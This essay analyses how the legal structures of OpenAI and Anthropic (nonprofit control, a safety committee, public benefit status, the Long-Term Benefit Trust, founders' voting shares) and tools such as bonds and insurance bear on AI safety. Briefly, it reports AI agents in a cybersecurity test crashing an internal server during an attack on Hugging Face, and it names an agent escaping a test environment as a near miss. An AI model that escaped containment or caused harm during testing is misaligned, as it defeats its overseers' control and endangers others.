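These structures achieve little, but Weiss explains that startups adopt them partly to protect directors who put safety first from investors who want higher profits. However, investors rarely sue the directors of startups. Delaware law, which governs most of these companies, also lets directors spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run.

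Technology companies may have other reasons for becoming public benefit corporations, such as appealing to younger employees or discouraging regulation. A developer that cares little about safety could want those things too, so outsiders can't infer much from the choice. Weiss also worries that unusual structures put off investors, and that most startups, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, couldn't afford to lose that funding.

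### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Altman's removal and return had set off the effort to restructure. Investors also wanted a change. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing a profit cap within two years.

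An ordinary startup could have restructured with its shareholders' approval. Because OpenAI was a charity, it also had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In May 2025, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The agreement followed "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

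OpenAI still removed the caps. It explained that they had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many great AGI companies. Competition would make profits less likely to reach the caps, so investors would have lost little by keeping them. Yet investors reportedly made their funding conditional on removing a cap. Perhaps they wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell.

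The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the final terms. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If the directors in the earlier example followed this rule, they would consider the full $2 billion of expected damage to the world and disregard the $1 billion that the model would earn.

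A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of that board. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The office must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's written consent.

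The Foundation also received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will get an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps or the number of additional shares. Suppose that under the old terms the nonprofit would have received $20 billion of the first $1 trillion that OpenAI paid out, and everything after that. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $2 trillion under the old terms, but only $780 billion plus the value of any additional shares under the new ones. The exchange therefore favors the nonprofit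 unless OpenAI becomes profitable enough that the caps would have mattered.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's defense

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main objection is that the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members, apart from Kolter. A director who had just approved a launch as a member of one board would have to judge it afresh on the other. Much of the committee's authority also rests on a document from September 2024 that OpenAI hasn't published, so outsiders don't know how much "safety and security" covers.

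Shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. This makes removal difficult for now, but it will get easier if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

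The additional shares give the Foundation itself a reason to hurry, because it gets them only if the company grows quickly enough. The Foundation's directors couldn't keep the money, but they might still want it for medical research or other good causes. The Foundation has also lost its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI.

Nonprofit control may suit OpenAI's managers as well. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report that in February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit while trying to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, these rights protect its managers from large shareholders and do little for the public. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because the nonprofit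 has never imposed its values on the company.

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it was fully complying with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It has also argued that donations and capped profits couldn't cover the cost of developing AGI, and that the Foundation would benefit most from OpenAI's success in the long term. The cost of development is a good reason for letting investors earn more, but not for giving the two boards nearly the same members, since appointing different people would cost very little.

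The 2025 terms also did little to reduce the pressures that brought Altman back. Employees still own shares, and their returns are no longer capped. Microsoft may have somewhat less influence because it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

### The safety committee in practice

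Weissman's claim that the nonprofit has never imposed its values looks too strong given later testimony. Kolter told a court in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee acted. A week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay to an important one. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked them to give up much.

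The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of the committee's oversight. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents being tested crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The committee could have intervened, because its authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as whether it releases them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

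The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. The agreements also required that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. As of early September, OpenAI hadn't named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a major OpenAI customer.

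### What the jury decided about Musk's lawsuit

Kolter was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business.

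On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jurors found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put the lawsuit outside a three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

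The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff counted against his claim. Usually only a nonprofit's directors or an attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Enforcement depends largely on the two attorneys general's offices that negotiated the 2025 terms, which can act only on breaches they learn about.

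### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said in its announcement that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The delay fits Altman's safety explanation, but OpenAI had already given a business reason for waiting.

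If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock market, it would have scattered shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales' theory. The Foundation's special shares should protect OpenAI from the bidder in their example, because someone who bought every ordinary share still couldn't appoint a director. But within hours of a halted release, employees could see from the share price how much it had cost them. The Foundation's board could also choose to give up its special shares. California would get notice, but the agreement doesn't give it an explicit veto.

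Foundations in Denmark have controlled listed companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for decades. *Amoral Drift* reports that such companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and that some separation between those directors and the company's managers seems to help keep the profit motive from taking over. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little of that separation.

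Foundation-owned companies generally do as well financially as others, but that doesn't show that a foundation would make an AI developer safer. Drinkers can judge Carlsberg's beer, and regulators review the evidence on Novo Nordisk's drugs before they go on sale, so neither company can easily earn more by secretly lowering its standards. An AI developer can earn more by secretly skipping safety tests, and its accounts will look better than a more careful rival's unless an accident follows.

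### What the nonprofit prevented

Without the nonprofit, OpenAI could probably have adopted its December 2024 plan with little interference. Instead, the attorneys general held up the restructuring for most of a year and preserved the Foundation's right to appoint directors, along with a committee that has since delayed at least two models. These effects came from the legal form, but they also depended on public officials willing to use their powers.

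The nonprofit didn't keep Altman out, preserve the caps on investors' returns or prevent the attack in July. The caps and the promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit were commitments about what OpenAI would do if it became enormously rich or built AGI. OpenAI withdrew both before they had cost its investors anything. Its conversion was only partial, but people who relied on those two promises in 2019 had no assurance that OpenAI wouldn't renegotiate them.

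## What do Anthropic's charter and trust bind it to?

Anthropic is bound by its charter, which makes it a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, and by an agreement that sets up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, whereas OpenAI began as a charity, which is why two attorneys general could hold up OpenAI's restructuring.

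### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives this benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

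Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They meet their duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A board might satisfy the law whether it released a risky model or held it back.

The duty matters more when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the site (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

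Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model who owns no shares can't sue over it. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,000 shares would be enough.

A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, requires a public report every year.

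A Delaware public benefit corporation can give up that status fairly easily. Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to agree. Now the board can propose the change and a simple majority of the votes can approve it, unless the charter requires more.

Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, xAI had dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, so for more than a year outsiders could have relied on a duty that xAI's directors no longer had.

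A public benefit corporation (PBC) has no nondistribution constraint, so it can pay profits to its shareholders, who in Anthropic's case include founders and employees. Under the founder's model, a dollar of profit is therefore still worth a full dollar to the person who decides how much to spend on safety. If Anthropic's structure makes its safety claims more credible, it must be because of who chooses the directors.

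### The trust as Anthropic designed it

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that PBC status permits directors to consider the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. It therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors.

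The trustees would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would choose a majority of the board within four years. It chose the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their successors since.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trust's outside legal designers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, although Anthropic may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data. They must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), they also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

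The trustees' appointees gained a majority on Anthropic's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined them. They lost it in May, when another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. As loops points out, the trustees still hadn't filled the seat in early October. They had the power to do so but had left it unused for more than four months, just before Anthropic adopted a new charter.

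### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs.

Just before the sale, Anthropic issued a single share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and no right to profits. Anthropic's leaders had never before held extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

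| Who fills the board seats | 2023 design, once complete | Early October 2026 | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | 3 of 5 | 4 of 7, one of them vacant | 3 of 7 |
| The trust, with a board committee's consent | – | – | 1 of 7 |
| Shareholders | 2 of 5 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |

The director whose appointment needs consent could decide a close vote. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates this director, but that the board's nominating committee must agree to her appointment or removal, and that the founders are expected to control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an exemption from such rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

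Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether Anthropic kept its promise that the trust would elect a majority of the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, which Anthropic can fairly call a majority, but the trustees can't be sure of getting their own choice in the fourth seat.

### If the trustees and the founders disagree

Suppose a new model is ready, but the trustees want three more months of testing and the founders want to release it now. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. The trustees therefore can't order a delay themselves and have to work through the directors.

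If the trust's three directors vote to wait and the three elected by shareholders vote to release, the seventh director's vote decides whether the board can tell management to wait. If she doesn't vote to wait, the release goes ahead unless the trustees can replace her, and the nominating committee can refuse the replacement. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, a refusal can send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

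So the trustees need either the seventh director or the employees. The employees would be choosing between their own managers and four or five people most of them have probably never met, and a delay might lower the value of their shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff sided with him. Anthropic's staff might care more about safety, but they would have to act quickly, because releasing a model takes much less time than contesting a board seat.

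Even the trust's three directors might disagree with the trustees, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees a direct veto in one situation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and another executive normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The veto could matter a great deal in a race between developers, when that argument is most tempting.

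Now suppose the founders want to wait and the trustees want to release. The founders run the company, so they can keep testing. To overrule them, the trust's directors would need the seventh vote and might have to dismiss the chief executive. The founders could therefore probably delay a release with little help, but anyone who wants more caution than they do has to build a coalition.

Ordinary investors have the least power. If every public shareholder voted for faster releases and the founders voted against, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering, according to Zinner, but their shares have no vote on general matters. This structure gives the company strong protection from impatient shareholders, but gives the public much less protection from impatient founders.

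Suppliers can still apply pressure through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose financing as well as sales if a delayed model caused it to miss a target. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The proceeds of the share sale also make a pause easier to afford, because they exceed the roughly $71 billion that Anthropic has to pay under its contracts in the year from September 30.

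### Who can change the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe".

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), which uses AI to check claims against source documents, reports that one threshold for the required supermajority rose from 75% of the voting power to 85% in November 2025. A second route depended on majorities of founders' and investors' shares. The percentages excluded some classes of shares, so they don't cover everything investors owned.

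These thresholds date from before the listing, when the founders had no special share and the employees no special votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. They could do so over the contested board seat, for example. The founders' shares already counted in one of the older routes, but the special share and the employees' votes make the trustees' power depend more heavily on the people who run the company and work there, whose decisions the trust was meant to check.

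The charter itself protected the trustees better. Before the listing, loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override them, and converting their special share into an ordinary one required their consent. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would weaken its rights. But the trust agreement determines who controls the share, so someone who could rewrite that agreement could change who controls it without amending the charter.

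The agreement wasn't public until Anthropic filed it with its prospectus in October 2026. For three years, Anthropic pointed to the trust as a safeguard while outsiders could not check how easily somebody could dismantle it.

Outsiders can now read the agreement, but few can enforce it. The trustees, the company and the founders' company each have that right. Sharma reports that other shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes to sue, and must hold them for a year before the lawsuit and until it ends. In a company worth well over $1 trillion, a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. An investor with $2 million in shares can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests, but would have to depend on insiders to defend the trust.

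### What the trustees and founders stand to gain

The trustees' share pays nothing, and they can't sell it. They therefore have no financial reason to hurry a release, but also none to oversee the company carefully. Directors of nonprofit hospitals are in much the same position, and they don't seem to supervise managers more closely than the paid directors of for-profit hospitals do.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew. Annual terms make it easier to replace someone who isn't doing the job, but they could also discourage a trustee from objecting alone. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. Those who left include Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs,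 a Harvard physicist. One position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical experience may find it hard to tell a serious warning from an ordinary disagreement among engineers.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which were worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave about $4 billion. If a successful launch raised the share price by 1%, a founder who kept the pledge would still gain about $40 million.

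The more a founder values charity, the less the pledge changes her motives. The founder in the earlier model values each unit of safety at 1 and would provide a safety of 1 in an ordinary for-profit. With the pledge, she keeps 20 cents of each dollar of profit and gives away 80. If she values a dollar given to charity at half a dollar of her own, each dollar of profit is worth 20 + 40 = 60 cents to her, and she provides a safety of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If she doesn't care about charity at all, she provides a safety of 5. If she values charity as much as her own money, a dollar of profit is still worth a dollar to her, and she provides a safety of 1, as she would without the pledge.

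People who care about what the money could do are the most likely to make such a pledge sincerely, so it may weaken their interest in profit less than it appears to. The pledge may be more useful as evidence of the founders' character than as a way to change their incentives. The founders also own the shares until they give them away, whereas a nonprofit's managers never had a right to the profits.

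The founders' voting power doesn't shrink much as they give away shares. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still have a say over the special share. That lets the founders give generously without handing control to investors. It also means they could eventually control a company in which they own very little, and so have less to lose if it does badly.

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Like the OpenAI Foundation's additional shares, they give people with charitable aims a reason to want the company to grow.

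If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds their special share, the share lapses. According to KSL, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover of the company. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees may one day matter more than they do now.

### Could the guardians do harm?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both of Harvard Law School, argue that people who protect a mission without answering to investors can hurt both the investors and the mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarizes their paper. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021,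 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and the dispute contributed to a drop of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value. Unilever then transferred rights that allowed the sales to continue, so the board didn't achieve its aim either.

They see the same pattern in the attempt to remove Altman, after which several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quotes the conclusion that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians’ attempt to increase safety". This is possible but hard to establish from one case. The researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under a different chief executive.

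The Ben & Jerry's case also supports giving a board more power. The board failed to stop the sales because Unilever could go around it, so a stronger board might have protected the mission better. Fried and Reiter could answer that a stronger board with poor judgment would have cost investors even more. An AI company's trustees could do harm by giving in, which might allow a disaster, or by blocking a model without good reason, which might let a less careful developer take the lead.

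Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure less dangerous for investors than OpenAI's because of the shareholders' failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They also acknowledge that directors may do less for safety if they know investors can override them. Their paper appeared before the November listing gave the founders their special share, so its description of investors' power needs some revision.

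### Is the trust too weak to matter?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the opposite worry, that the trust's drafters could accidentally leave it without real power. The trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which is difficult even with a well-drafted agreement. The post's narrower concern was that a supermajority of shareholders might easily be able to overrule the trustees. Readers can now check this because the agreement has been published, but the listing has added founders and employees to the people the trustees may have to persuade.

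Anthropic and its legal designers called the trust an experiment and argued that nobody is likely to get such a structure right the first time. They said somebody would have to be able to correct the mistake if the trustees turned out to be incompetent or started pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic set the required supermajority to rise over time so that the trust would become harder to undo as the company gained experience and its models became more dangerous.

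A permanent body that nobody could correct would be alarming, but the people with the power to correct the trust have an interest in the outcome. If the trustees blocked a release worth $10 billion, that alone might lead shareholders or staff to conclude sincerely that the trustees had failed. An outside judge, such as a court or a regulator, could better tell a failed experiment from a successful but expensive one. California's agreement with OpenAI can't end without the state's consent, but Anthropic has no comparable agreement.

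### Decisions that would show whether the trust binds

Anthropic has already passed up some revenue. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. Anthropic presented the second decision as a way to save computing power for research and safety, although a company interested only in profit might also have focused on its strongest products. Both decisions are evidence about the managers' priorities, but they don't show that the trust could have forced unwilling managers to make them.

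The evidence would be stronger if a trust-elected director opposed the founders on a question with a lot of money at stake and kept her seat, or if the trustees replaced a director for being too willing to approve releases. A refusal to approve a risk report would be even stronger evidence if it delayed an important model and Anthropic published the reason. If the nominating committee rejected the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, the employees' vote would show how much support the trustees have inside the company.

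Outsiders will now see some of these events. American securities rules require listed companies to report changes to their directors and charters, usually within four business days. The rules don't generally require a company to disclose that trustees privately asked for a delay and were refused. Years without a public dispute could therefore mean that the founders and trustees agree, that the founders give way before a dispute starts, or that the trustees ask for very little.

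Filling the vacancies is an easier test, because it costs Anthropic no revenue. The trustees could choose a fifth member who understands safety testing and has no ties to the founders. They could also fill empty board seats within weeks, so that the board majority they appoint is in place when they need it.

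## Can a developer stake enough for its safety claims to be believed?

A delay that cost Anthropic a great deal of money would give outsiders better evidence of its priorities than its charter does. A developer of any legal form can try to earn trust by staking something valuable on its safety claims. As with schooling in Spence's signaling model, the sacrifice has to be greater for an unsafe developer than for a safe one, or both will make it.

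### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists developed much of the theory of costly signaling to explain how governments convince one another of their intentions. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that war can result when nobody can send a credible signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Toner was then a director of OpenAI and voted to dismiss Altman a month later.

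The brief distinguishes four kinds of signal by when the sender bears the cost. The last column below gives an assessment of whether each example would be costlier for an unsafe developer than for a safe one.

| Kind of signal | When the developer pays | AI example | Does it cost an unsafe developer more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models | Yes, if people find out about breaches |
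| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | A large testing facility | Not by itself |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of outside checks on how its data centers use their chips | Yes, if the checks can expose something |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn the money back | Research on models that people can interpret | Perhaps, if only a developer that uses the research earns the money back |

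An expensive signal can still be uninformative if it costs an unsafe developer no more than it costs a safe one. For example, an unsafe developer could build the same $1 billion testing center as a safe developer and ignore the results.

### How large a bond would have to be

Tying hands is easiest to analyze when a developer loses a fixed sum for breaking its promise. Suppose a developer deposits a bond of K dollars with a neutral party and forfeits it if investigators trace serious harm to its models. In return, customers and regulators believe its safety claims, which is worth B to the developer. A safe developer loses the bond with probability p, and an unsafe one loses it with a higher probability r.

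The safe developer will post the bond if its expected loss, pK, is no more than B. The unsafe developer will refuse if its expected loss, rK, is more than B. The bond therefore separates them when

pK ≤ B < rK.

Suppose a developer gains $5 billion (B) by posting a bond, and the chance of forfeiting it is 1% for a safe developer (p) and 10% for an unsafe one (r). If the bond is $100 billion, the safe developer expects to lose $1 billion and posts it, while the unsafe developer expects to lose $10 billion and doesn't. The same happens with any bond above $50 billion and up to $500 billion. Both developers would post a smaller bond, and neither would post a larger one.

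These figures assume that investigators trace every serious harm to its source. If they trace only one in five, the safe developer's chance of losing the bond falls to 0.2% and the unsafe developer's to 2%. The bond then has to be more than $250 billion and at most $2.5 trillion.

Hardly any company could deposit that much. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. The roughly $117 billion from its November share sale would have brought this to about $248 billion, just short of the higher minimum. But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, so it couldn't leave the money in an account. Even a $100 billion deposit would cost a developer $5 billion a year, as much as it gains from being believed, if it could have earned an extra 5% a year by investing the money in its business.

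A developer could promise to pay after a disaster instead of depositing the money, but it can't lose more than it has. Suppose an unsafe developer worth $60 billion promises to pay $250 billion. With a 2% chance of having to pay, it expects to lose only $1.2 billion, so it will still make the promise. Pledging shares has a similar problem, because a disaster bad enough to trigger the payment would probably also make the shares worth much less.

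The calculation also assumes that developers know how safe they are. A developer with a 10% chance of causing a traceable disaster may believe that its chance is 1%, and it will post the bond as confidently as a developer whose chance really is 1%. So although a bond can discourage a developer from lying about known risks, it can't reveal risks the developer has overlooked.

No bond works for the worst harms. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect, so the threat of forfeiting even $2.5 trillion would give a developer no further reason for caution. Anthropic does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the warning is weak evidence that a developer is safe, because listing a risk helps protect a company from lawsuits by investors, and an unsafe developer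 would want that protection too.

One way around this is to make the developer pay for near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and people would survive them to claim the money. But the developer is usually the first to know of a near miss, and sometimes the only one, so the bond would also give it a financial reason to keep quiet.

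### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn a bond that is too large for one company into a yearly premium. To cover a $50 billion payment, an insurer that broke even would charge the safe developer $500 million and the unsafe one $5 billion. A low premium would be evidence of safety from someone with money at stake. If the insurer couldn't tell the two apart and half its customers were unsafe, it would have to charge everyone $2.75 billion. Both developers would pay that to gain $5 billion, so outsiders couldn't tell from the insurance which one was safe.

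Insurers are far from being able to tell which developers are safe. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) explains that they lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous. They had similar trouble with cyberattacks, where judging a customer's risk can require technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems. Cyber insurance became more available as incidents accumulated. The same might happen with AI insurance, but past incidents will be a poor guide to what more capable models do.

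Developers have bought very little insurance compared with the size of the bond. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, less than 1% of the smallest bond that would work in the example. One person told the *Financial Times* that the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright claim, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

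Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI company's mistake (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*). Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so a single flaw could hurt them all at once. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

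Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI risks from some business liability policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products or finished work.

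LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers have won approval in all 50 states to exclude AI from standard policies. In July 2026 it was still unclear how many would do so. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

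Some insurers may prefer to charge more for AI risks, and a few already sell policies for them, mostly narrow ones. Businesses that lose their cover will also have more reason to demand that developers compensate them for failures, which could give developers a larger stake in their customers' safety. Such agreements would do less for people who never signed a contract.

A law can require companies to stake large sums on safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, American nuclear plants must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to worry about carelessness at other companies' plants.

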